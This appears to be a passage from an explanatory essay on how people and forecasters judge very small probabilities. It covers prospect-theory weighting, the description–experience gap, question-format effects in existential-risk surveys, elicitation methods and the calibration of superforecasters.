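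Random error like Dana's does not fully explain the death estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues used geometric means, in which an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out. Dana's geometric means are exactly right for both types of building, but the students' were compressed. This may be partly because some errors are lopsided. Botulism killed two people a year, so an estimate could easily be hundreds of times too high but could not be much too low without reaching zero.

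People who are unsure may also move their estimates toward a typical value, which can be sensible. If Dana knew how large her errors were, she would replace every estimate of 1 in 1,000 with about 1 in 200 and become better calibrated. Anna's estimate of 0.5% for every building was the extreme case. So people with little information may have to compress their estimates to be well calibrated.

### How much a stated probability counts in a choice

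Researchers can study weighting separately from belief by telling people the exact probability. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) introduced the standard theory of how people then choose, as an alternative to expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Prospect theory replaces that probability with a decision weight, which can be larger or smaller than the probability.

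Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these weights. They asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between a gamble and various certain amounts of money, until it was clear what each gamble was worth to them. The median student valued a 1% chance of winning $200 at $10, which is five times its average payout of $2. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their results with the formula

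*w*(*p*) = *p*ᵞ / (*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ)¹ᐟᵞ,

where *p* is the stated probability and *w*(*p*) is its weight. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

For a 1% chance of a gain, *p*ᵞ is 0.01 to the power 0.61, or about 0.060. The denominator is about 1.09, so the weight is 0.055. For a 1-in-10,000 chance, *p*ᵞ is about 0.0036 and the denominator is very close to 1, so the weight is about 0.0036.

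| Stated probability | Weight for gains | Weight for losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0017 |
| Ratio of the last two weights | 15 | 23 |

The formula overweights both probabilities, 1% by a factor of about four to six and 1 in 10,000 by a factor of about 17 to 36. As a result, although 1% is 100 times as likely as 1 in 10,000, its weight is only about 15 times as large for gains and 23 times as large for losses. For very small probabilities the weight is approximately *p*ᵞ, so differences on a logarithmic scale shrink to about 61% of their size for gains and 69% for losses.

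This could change the decision about the hazard that would kill a million people. Suppose the government knows for certain that the risk is 1 in 10,000. Removing the hazard would then save 100 lives on average, while roads and hospitals would save 1,000. If officials counted each death equally but weighted the risk by the formula, the hazard would feel as bad as about 1,700 certain deaths. Even with an accurate estimate, they would remove the hazard and save 900 fewer lives on average than if they had chosen roads and hospitals. But Tversky and Kahneman's students also gave slightly less importance to each extra dollar as a loss grew, and officials who felt that way about deaths would narrowly choose roads and hospitals.

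### How far down the scale the evidence reaches

These calculations apply the formula to probabilities far below those that Tversky and Kahneman tested. The lowest was 1%, which they tested with only two gains and two losses, and the results were uneven. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3 for certain, which is 1.5 times the average loss, but treated a 1% chance of winning $200 as equivalent to gaining $10 for certain, which is five times the average gain.

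Tversky and Kahneman described their formula as a reasonably good approximation between 5% and 95%. A 1-in-10,000 chance is 500 times smaller than the lower end of that range. They warned that weights are irregular near zero, where people may greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it completely.

Other formulas fit moderate probabilities about as well but give different weights to very small ones. One popular alternative, from the economist Drazen Prelec, gives a probability the weight exp(−(−ln *p*)ᵅ). With α set to 0.65, a typical value, the weight for 1% is 0.067, close to Tversky and Kahneman's figure for gains. But the weight for 1 in 10,000 is 0.014, about four times theirs. Prelec's formula therefore gives 1% less than 5 times the weight of 1 in 10,000, while theirs gives it 15 times the weight. The experiments give good evidence that people respond too little to differences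 among moderate probabilities, but the weights for 1 in 10,000 depend mainly on the choice of formula.

### Learning about rare events from experience

People often have to act without anyone telling them the probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a parent and a doctor who disagree about a childhood vaccine. The parent has read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after receiving it. The doctor may know this figure too, but has also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. At that rate, a doctor who vaccinates 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of seeing no seizures.

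Hertwig and colleagues tested whether this difference affects choices. They asked 100 Israeli students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing which to play for money.

The rarest outcome in the experiment was a 32-point win, which had a 2.5% chance. Students chose between that gamble and a 25% chance of winning 3 points, which is worth slightly less on average. Among students who read the description, 64% chose the 2.5% chance, compared with only 12% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, students who learned from experience generally chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was, while those who read descriptions chose as if it were more likely.

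The students who pressed buttons did so a median of only 15 times per problem, or seven or eight times for each button. As a result, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict, and many never saw it.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, argued that sampling error explains nearly the whole effect. After eight presses of the button with the 2.5% chance, 82% of people will have seen only zeros. As far as they know, that button has no chance of winning, so preferring the other one doesn't mean they give a 2.5% chance too little weight. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data and found that most choices fitted prospect theory once they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen.

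Fox and Hadar also ran a similar experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97, but the samples themselves were misleading. Prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of choices when Fox and Hadar applied it to these estimates, compared with 40% when they used the true probabilities. The typical error in the estimates was about 6 percentage points, which is small relative to a probability of 80% but six times as large as a probability of 1%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people remember the frequency of very rare events.

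Later work mostly supports Fox and Hadar. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between description and experience, but a gap remained even with almost no sampling error. People also seemed to weight probabilities differently in the two situations when one option was a sure thing. *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Description–Experience Gap* (2022) tested four possible causes in one experiment. Only the shortage of rare events in people's samples produced a significant gap by itself. When the researchers corrected for it, people gave rare events too much weight whether they had learned from description or from experience.

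Most "rare" outcomes in this research have probabilities of 10% or 20%. Small samples are a much bigger problem for the risks considered here. After eight trials, more than nine in ten people will have seen no event under either risk, so both look like zero to them. The few who do see an event will have seen it once in eight trials, which suggests a risk of 12.5%. Personal experience therefore makes most people too relaxed about a rare hazard and a few much too worried, and it doesn't help either group tell 1% from 1 in 10,000.

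### Treating tiny risks as zero

Some people ignore a small risk even when they know about it. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) discusses laboratory experiments in which participants were more willing to insure against a fairly likely small loss than against an unlikely large one, even when the average loss was the same. These results conflict with the formula, which gives unlikely losses so much extra weight that insurance against rare disasters should be easy to sell. One explanation is that people don't worry about risks below some threshold of probability.

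McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, auctioned insurance against losses of various probabilities in a laboratory. When the chance of a loss was 1%, people divided into two groups, with some bidding nothing and others bidding far more than the average loss. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, most of the 25 students preferred to pay a sure amount rather than face a loss with a probability of 10% or less, but three usually took the risk.

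A single weighting curve can be a poor description of the individuals whose responses it averages. Suppose that half of a group gives a 1% risk no weight and the other half gives it a weight of 0.08. The average is 0.04, about what Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives for losses, but nobody in the group gives the risk that weight.

Ignoring tiny risks, unlike compressing them, can exaggerate the difference between two risks. A person who ignores risks below 1 in 1,000 will take a 1% risk seriously and dismiss a 1-in-10,000 risk. The same person will treat 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as identical. Someone who ignores risks below 2% will dismiss all three.

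### Weighting as a product of noise

Prospect theory describes how people weight probabilities without explaining why. Several recent theories attribute the pattern to noise in the brain, which would give errors of belief and distorted choices a common cause. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities*, combine several of these theories into one model with two stages:

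- **Encoding.** The brain turns a probability into an internal signal, with some random error.
- **Decoding.** The brain works backward from the signal to a best estimate, using Bayes' rule to combine the signal with its expectations about which probabilities are common.

Tong and colleagues proved that when the noise is small, the average error in the estimate comes mainly from three effects. Estimates near 0 and 1 move inward because a probability cannot lie outside those limits. Estimates also move toward values the person expects to encounter often, and away from the parts of the scale that the brain encodes most precisely. This third effect resembles what happened to Dana's averages. If the brain distinguishes very small probabilities more finely than moderate ones, a noisy signal for 1% could have come from a slightly smaller probability or a considerably larger one, so the best estimate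 is above 1%.

According to Tong and colleagues, the familiar pattern of probability weighting implies that people encode probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1. This fits the intuition that the difference between no risk and a 1% risk is larger than the difference between 50% and 51%, though people also seem to distort probabilities near 0 and 1 the most in relative terms.

They tested the model on data from 86 people who had estimated the percentage of black or white dots in a picture. The version that fitted the data best allowed any pattern of precision, and in that fit precision was indeed highest near 0 and 1. They found the same pattern in data on how people price lotteries and choose between gambles. In a new experiment, they showed people dot pictures in which the percentages clustered around two values. People's expectations shifted toward those values, while the pattern of precision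 stayed roughly the same. That may help explain why the turning point in the death estimates was so far below 1%. If people move uncertain estimates toward the values they expect, the direction of the error depends on the other risks they have in mind.

Theories of this kind differ on what happens to extremely small probabilities. In some, the brain's signal is proportional to log odds however small the probability is. The step from 1 in 10,000 to 1% would then be about as easy to notice as the step from 1% to 50%. In another, which Tong and colleagues call the bounded log-odds model, the signal stops changing below some limit. If a person's limit were 1 in 500, then 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million would produce the same signal, and the person couldn't tell them apart by thinking carefully about it.

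Judgements about proportions of dots can't show whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk. A picture would need 10,000 dots to show a proportion of 1 in 10,000, and nobody would notice the one dot that differed. Tong and colleagues also fitted their most flexible model on a grid of 200 points between 0 and 1, so each step was about half a percentage point. Everything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 falls within the first step.

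## How much does the answer depend on the way the question is asked?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of various disasters, including human extinction by 2100. The institute also asked 912 college graduates from the general public the extinction question. Their median answer was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts.

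The institute then asked the same group again in a different way, and the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. By comparison, a 1% risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk differ only by a factor of 100.

### Two changes at once

In the first survey, people answered with a percentage. In the follow-up, they read a list of ten events with known probabilities and then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

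Either change could have lowered the answers. In percentages, 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, which few people would think of writing. In the "1 in X" format, people only have to add zeros to give a smaller number. The list could also have lowered the answers, because it showed people that very small probabilities were acceptable and gave them some to copy. The median answer was close to the chance of a newborn becoming president.

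| | No list | List of ten known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | 5% | No data |
| **"1 in X"** | No data | 1 in 15 million |

To separate the two causes, researchers would need to assign people at random to all four versions. This would also remove another possible cause. These people were answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

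In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said his team had repeated the survey without the smallest probabilities on the list. Several people then chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought they might be very badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

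If respondents only meant "very low", they were just ranking extinction at the bottom of the list, and the researchers had decided what number was there. The same could be true of some people who answered 5% in the first survey, since 5% is near the bottom of the percentages people use in daily life. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. As an example, Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

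The survey shows that a median answer of 5% from the public is very weak evidence that the public believes the risk is 5%. The same is true of the median answer of 1 in 15 million. The survey can't show which answer is closer to the truth.

### Chemical plants and evaluability

People can also struggle to use a small probability that someone else has given them. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) ran experiments in which people read about the likelihood of serious accidents at a chemical plant. The researchers wanted to know whether people could compare the safety of different plants, and what information would help.

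In "Making Low Probabilities Useful" (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. They compared the risk of an accident at a chemical plant with other risks, such as death in a car accident. They thought a useful comparison must have a known probability and involve a situation that people already have feelings about.

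Kunreuther and colleagues explain this with "evaluability", a concept from the psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues. A number is hard to evaluate without something to compare it with. Suppose one town learns that its chemical plant has a 1% chance of a deadly leak each year, and another learns that its plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Residents of both towns might think "unlikely, but frightening" and be about equally worried. They would immediately know which plant was more dangerous if they saw both figures, but most people live near one plant and see only its figure.

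People who see both figures may still not react in proportion to them. A resident could know that one plant is more dangerous but be only twice as worried about it, even though the risk is 100 times as high.

Evaluability may also help to explain the extinction survey, where people had to turn a feeling about the risk into a number. Someone who doesn't know how worrying a 1-in-10,000 risk should be will also find it hard to know when to give that figure as an estimate.

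### Percentages, frequencies and scales

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises that frequencies, such as "5 in every 100 people", may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, because the percentages would need decimals. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Some readers think a 1-in-700 risk is larger than a 1-in-500 risk because 700 is larger than 500. Writers can avoid this by describing a 1% risk as 100 in 10,000 when they compare it with 1 in 10,000.

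Probabilities are sometimes clearer than frequencies. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments with weather forecasts. In one, by Joslyn and Nichols, people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. An earlier series by Joslyn and colleagues found that the format mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make. For instance, a forecast of the chance of staying above freezing is a poor match for deciding whether to grit the roads. But weather forecasts usually involve probabilities of 10% or more, so these experiments are weak evidence about which format works best for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

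A format can also make small answers impossible to give. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project that required doctors to supply thousands of probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers first asked them to mark their answers on a line from 0 to 1, with 0.5 in the middle. The doctors were uncomfortable with the line because it gave them so little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks neatly. On a line 10 cm long, the mark for 1 in 10,000 would be a hundredth of a millimetre from the end, which is less than the width of a pencil line.

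The researchers also asked the doctors to imagine 100 patients and say how many would have a certain feature. The lowest whole number above zero is one patient, or 1%. A doctor who believed the true figure was 1 in 10,000 would have to answer either zero or a number 100 times too high.

A logarithmic scale spreads out small probabilities. *The Improbability Scale* proposes using minus the base-10 logarithm of the probability, so that a certainty scores 0 and each extra point means an event is ten times less likely. Based on experience at the time, a major failure on the next Space Shuttle launch scored 2.3 (about 1 in 200). The near-term goal was 4.0 (1 in 10,000).

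| Format | 1% risk | 1-in-10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1% | 0.01% |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Frequency with a fixed denominator | 100 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mark on a 10 cm line from 0 to 1 | 1 mm from the end | 0.01 mm from the end |
| Improbability Scale | 2 | 4 |

The argument for the Improbability Scale is that its small numbers are easy to remember, but that doesn't establish that people who use it give more accurate answers. They also have to remember that a higher score means a lower risk, and that a risk scored 4 is 100 times smaller than one scored 2, not half the size. And if some people's sense of probability stops changing below a certain limit, as the bounded log-odds model implies, a new scale won't help them tell apart risks below that limit.

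### Familiar risks and paired comparisons

Another remedy is a "ladder" of familiar risks, which people can use to place an unfamiliar one. Unlike a change of format, the ladder follows directly from the chemical plant experiments. The Immunisation Coalition's *Relatable risks*, an Australian list of this kind, gives the chance of being killed in a car accident in a year as 1 in 18,000, of dying on a skydive as 1 in 100,000, of being killed by an assault in a year as 1 in 105,000, and of drowning in the bath over a lifetime as 1 in 685,000.

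The ladder mixes risks per year, per jump and per lifetime. Drowning in the bath looks between six and seven times less likely than being killed by an assault, but the drowning figure covers a lifetime. If a lifetime is 80 years, the risk of drowning in the bath is about 1 in 55 million per year, or around 500 times less likely than being killed by an assault. Someone who used the ladder for an annual risk could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 80 because of the mixed units, without misjudging anything.

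In the interview, Karger showed how comparison with a familiar risk can improve an estimate. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The correct answer was around 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was too low by at least a factor of 20 and the second by less than a factor of two.

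This is only one example, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether the method works on average. Rodriguez also knew something about how lightning deaths compare with deaths from stings, whereas the extinction surveyasked for a much harder comparison, between human extinction and a lightning strike. When people lack that kind of knowledge, a list may just pull their answers toward its own numbers. Even a single reference figure had this effect in Lichtenstein and colleagues' study of death rates. Students gave higher estimates for rare causes after reading the figure for car accidents than after reading the lower one for electrocution.

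In a paired comparison, a person says only whether the risk in question is more or less likely than a known one, without giving a number. The study of death rates suggests that people are better at this than at estimating how far apart two risks are.

A series of comparisons can still produce a rough number. The government with a million lives at stake only needs to know whether its hazard is above or below 1 in 1,000, so it could ask experts to compare the hazard with several known risks near that level. This would work only if the experts judged the known risks accurately. Averaging many answers would not remove an error that most people made, such as believing that homicide kills more people than diabetes.

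### Breaking an event into steps

Forecasters can avoid estimating very small probabilities directly by splitting an event into steps. If a disaster requires four things to happen in turn, and each has a 1-in-10 chance given the ones before it, the disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance. People have much more experience with 1-in-10 chances than with 1-in-10,000 chances. Engineers do something similar with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail.

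This method works well if errors in the steps are independent. A forecaster who is equally likely to double or halve each of the four probabilities will end up within a factor of four of the right answer seven times out of eight. But errors in the same direction compound. A forecaster who says 20% instead of 10% at each step gets 1 in 625, which is 16 times too high. This could easily happen, since people tend to overestimate small probabilities when they are unsure.

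A chain of steps also covers only one route to the disaster. The forecaster has to add the probabilities of any other routes, and forgetting one makes the total too low. Even a complete list of routes can mislead people. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines the finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every route to it. One explanation is that the low figures make people think of reasons why the outcome won't happen. When Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the original experiments, they found that much of the effect came from a small group who gave extremely low estimates. The researchers suspected that people were misunderstanding the numbers.

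For example, suppose a disaster could happen by four separate routes, each with a 0.25% chance, and at most one of them can occur. The total risk is 1%. Someone who multiplied the four chances, as if they were steps on a single route, would get about 1 in 26 billion.

Researchers who model risks from AI would like forecasters to estimate the probabilities of individual steps, because experts in the relevant fields are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists whether superforecasters can give useful estimates as an open question. Its example is the probability that a given ability in a language model provides meaningful help with one step of a cyberattack. That probability may be well above 1%, but it is unfamiliar, and splitting an event into steps helps only if people can judge the steps.

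### The plan to test these methods

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, announced a plan to find better ways of eliciting low probabilities. They describe a "Heisenberg effect" in which people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it far too much weight when a researcher asks them to think about it. If they are right, asking the question inflates the estimate, and no survey can measure what people believed before they were asked.

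This is plausible, but the institute's own survey suggests that it is only part of the explanation. The follow-up also asked people to think about extinction, and their estimates fell to almost zero. Whether a question inflates an estimate seems to depend on what is presented alongside it.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned mainly to test whether top forecasters, with good incentives, can make judgements about tiny probabilities that don't contradict each other, and whether their judgements are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. It also planned to try paired comparisons with known risks such as lightning. Stan Pinsent, replying to the institute and Morris, suggested asking people for the order of magnitude before asking for a number, and showing them what their answers imply. For example, a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from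 all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% has implied that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and might want to reconsider.

Consistency is easier to test than accuracy, but a forecaster can be perfectly consistent while overestimating every small risk by a factor of 100. Tests in the simulated worlds would reveal that error, although a person who learns to judge probabilities in a simulation may not do as well with real disasters.

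The institute connects these tests to some people's argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should take the precaution of treating a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. Pinsent objected that the error probably goes mostly the other way, with people saying 0.001% when they believe 0.000001%. Even if that is right, a government still wouldn't know what to do with a forecast of 0.000001%, because the lowest forecasts are the most likely to be too low, as with Dana's estimates of fire risk.

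By September 2024, according to Karger, the institute had early results from a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of low probabilities than others. The team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up or which method was best.

Karger prefers to test people with questions about causes of death, because researchers can look up the answers. Unlike human extinction, these questions have base rates. Karger hopes to narrow that gap with questions of intermediate difficulty, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. A method that improved answers to those questions would be more likely to work for extinction than an untested one. But the improvement might come from helping people use a base rate, in which case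 it wouldn't carry over to extinction.

### Are experts less affected?

One could object that the extinction survey is weak evidence about experts. Members of the public may never have thought about the chance of human extinction, so almost any detail of the question could change their answers. Experts have often settled on a number already, and superforecasters practise turning beliefs into probabilities.

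There is some indirect evidence that question format affects superforecasters less than other people. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, found that across a range of tasks, superforecasters matched or beat other groups at giving similar answers to similar cases, distinguishing between different ones and obeying the rules of probability. People with these skills should be less likely to give 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another.

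The evidence on subject experts is less reassuring. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers about future progress. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50%. Others gave a number of years and asked for the probability. The two kinds of question are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers for every prediction in the survey. The researchers were experts, like the cancer specialists who spaced their marks neatly along a line, and they were answering questions about their own field. The probabilities were also moderate, which should have made them easier to judge than 1 in 10,000.

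Experts who have settled on a number may still give more stable answers than the public. In the tournament, months of debate only halved the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, from 6% to 3%. But a stable estimate can be wrong. People usually discuss extinction risk in percentages, so that format may have influenced the number an expert chose years ago, as it led the public to say 5%. Asked again in the "1 in X" format, that expert could convert 5% to 1 in 20 without reconsidering it.

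A direct test would randomly assign experts and superforecasters to different versions of the question. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet shown either group the list of known probabilities. Even a much smaller effect than the public's could matter a great deal. The public's median fell by almost six orders of magnitude. If the superforecasters' median for human extinction fell by a third as many orders of magnitude, it would go from 1% to about 1 in 9,000.

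## How accurate are the best human forecasters below 1%?

The largest body of evidence on skilled forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, an academic team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2011 to 2015, the volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. At the end of each year, the project labeled the most accurate 2% of them "superforecasters".

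### Rounding the forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether small differences between these probabilities contained any information. They rounded 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions to coarser values and compared the Brier scores before and after. If a forecaster has good reason to say 3% on one question and 11% on another, replacing both with 7% should make the scores worse. If the difference is only noise, rounding should not worsen the scores and might even improve them.

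In one version, they divided the scale into seven equal bands and rounded every forecast to the middle of its band, so anything from 0 to 14% became about 7%. Superforecasters lost the most accuracy in the lowest and highest bands. Their Brier scores became 85.8% worse on average and 32.2% worse on the median question. For all forecasters together, the average loss was 3.4%, and rounding slightly improved the score on the median question.

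The 85.8% is less impressive than it looks, because good Brier scores for forecasts near zero are tiny, so even a small change is large in proportion. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 1% chance, the expected score is 0.0099. Rounding the forecast to about 7% raises the score to about 0.0137, which is 38% worse but only 0.004 higher.

The loss also doesn't show that superforecasters can tell 1% from 1 in 10,000. If very few events in the lowest band happened, a forecaster who said 1% every time would beat one who said 7% every time, without being able to tell any of the events apart. Friedman and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating the test with forecasts rounded to the average forecast in each band instead of the midpoint, and their overall findings held. But rounding within a narrower band is a better test of skill near 1%.

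Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) rounded forecasts of 0–5% to about 3% in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an earlier draft based on 764,448 forecasts and 288 questions. The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became. A negative number means that rounding improved them.

| Forecasts rounded to a single value | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
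|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% (2018 paper) | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 0–5% (2015 draft) | −2.2% | −3.6% | 27.2% | 0.4% |
| 0–5%, in a question's last two weeks (2015 draft) | 48% | 27% | 1,077% | 325% |

On the median question, superforecasters lost almost no accuracy when every forecast from 0 to 5% was replaced with the same number. None of the four figures in that row is statistically distinguishable from zero. The draft's own median loss for the 0–14% band was 78.5%, so the drop is not a result of comparing two datasets. Superforecasters seem to have been much better at recognizing that an event was unlikely than at judging how unlikely it was.

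Friedman was more optimistic when the draft came out. In *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, an article from the Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass atrocities, he said the data showed that forecasters could reliably distinguish a 5% chance from a 2% chance. But both numbers fall within the 0–5% band, and rounding forecasts within that band did little harm to their accuracy.

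The last row of the table is better evidence of skill. When a question had less than two weeks to run, the median Brier score for superforecasters' low forecasts was 0.00021, the score for giving about 1.4% to an event that doesn't happen. They were usually right to go below 3%, but they also had an easy reason to do so, since an event that hasn't happened with nine days left has little time to happen. Even here, a few surprises raised the mean score to 0.119, more than 500 times the median, because a forecast near zero scores almost 1 when the event does happen.

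These data stop at about 1%. Friedman and colleagues considered no scale finer than whole percentages, so someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 must choose between 0% and 1%. They also calculated logarithmic scores, but first changed every 0% to 1% to avoid infinite penalties. That removed any difference between a forecaster who meant 1% and one who had rounded 1 in 10,000 down to zero.

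Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal probability bands each person could use before further precision stopped helping. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. Each band would be about nine percentage points wide, so a 1% risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk would both fall in the lowest band.

### Events that forecasters called impossible

The Good Judgment Project collected many forecasts of 0%, which amount to claims that something can't happen. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. Overall, the forecasters were very well calibrated. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time.

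Calibration was much worse at the extreme. People said they were certain in 7.8% of the forecasts, or nearly 39,000, and they were right only 84% of the time. Being certain of one answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the other 0%, so outcomes that forecasters had ruled out happened about 16% of the time. Forecasters who were 95% sure were right more often, 90% of the time.

These errors resemble those that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found when people gave extreme odds. But Moore and colleagues' figures cover all the volunteers, and superforecasters may well have done better. The 39,000 forecasts also amount to far fewer independent trials, because many people answered the same 344 questions and one surprise could make hundreds of them wrong at once.

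Forecasters who were certain early in a question's life did especially badly. Moore and colleagues suggest that some of them were gambling on an excellent score, in which case their 0% was partly a tactic rather than an honest estimate. An hour of training at the start cut overconfidence among people working alone from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, but accuracy still dropped near 100% in both trained and untrained groups.

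None of these analyses tests forecasts of 1 in 1,000 or below. IARPA avoided questions about events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because it considered such questions too easy. Even if all 380 questions in the larger study had been about independent events, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance, there would have been a 68% chance that none of them happened.

### Estimates of human extinction

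The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered much smaller risks than IARPA's questions did. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. At the end, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times as high.

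The experts' median had fallen from 6%, but the gap remained wide. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence confirming their existing views, especially on questions too distant for a wrong answer to embarrass them. In support, they report that participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

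Another explanation for the extreme long-run forecasts is that the forecasters expect AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable. Someone who believes this should give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. This belief doesn't explain as easily why they overestimated other people's forecasts, but that is a mistake about other people and not necessarily about AI.

Individual forecasts also differed much more than the two medians do. When the forecasts of extinction from AI are converted to annual risks, leaving out answers of exactly zero, the 95th percentile is almost 500,000 times the 5th. Many of these participants had excellent records on ordinary questions, but they still didn't give even roughly the same answer to this one.

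### What the short-run questions can settle

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

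| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by considerably less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give if the questions were independent. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On green technology, for example, both were too optimistic, the experts more so.

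More recent forecasts of AI show a similar pattern. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with various groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Some forecasts were closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low.

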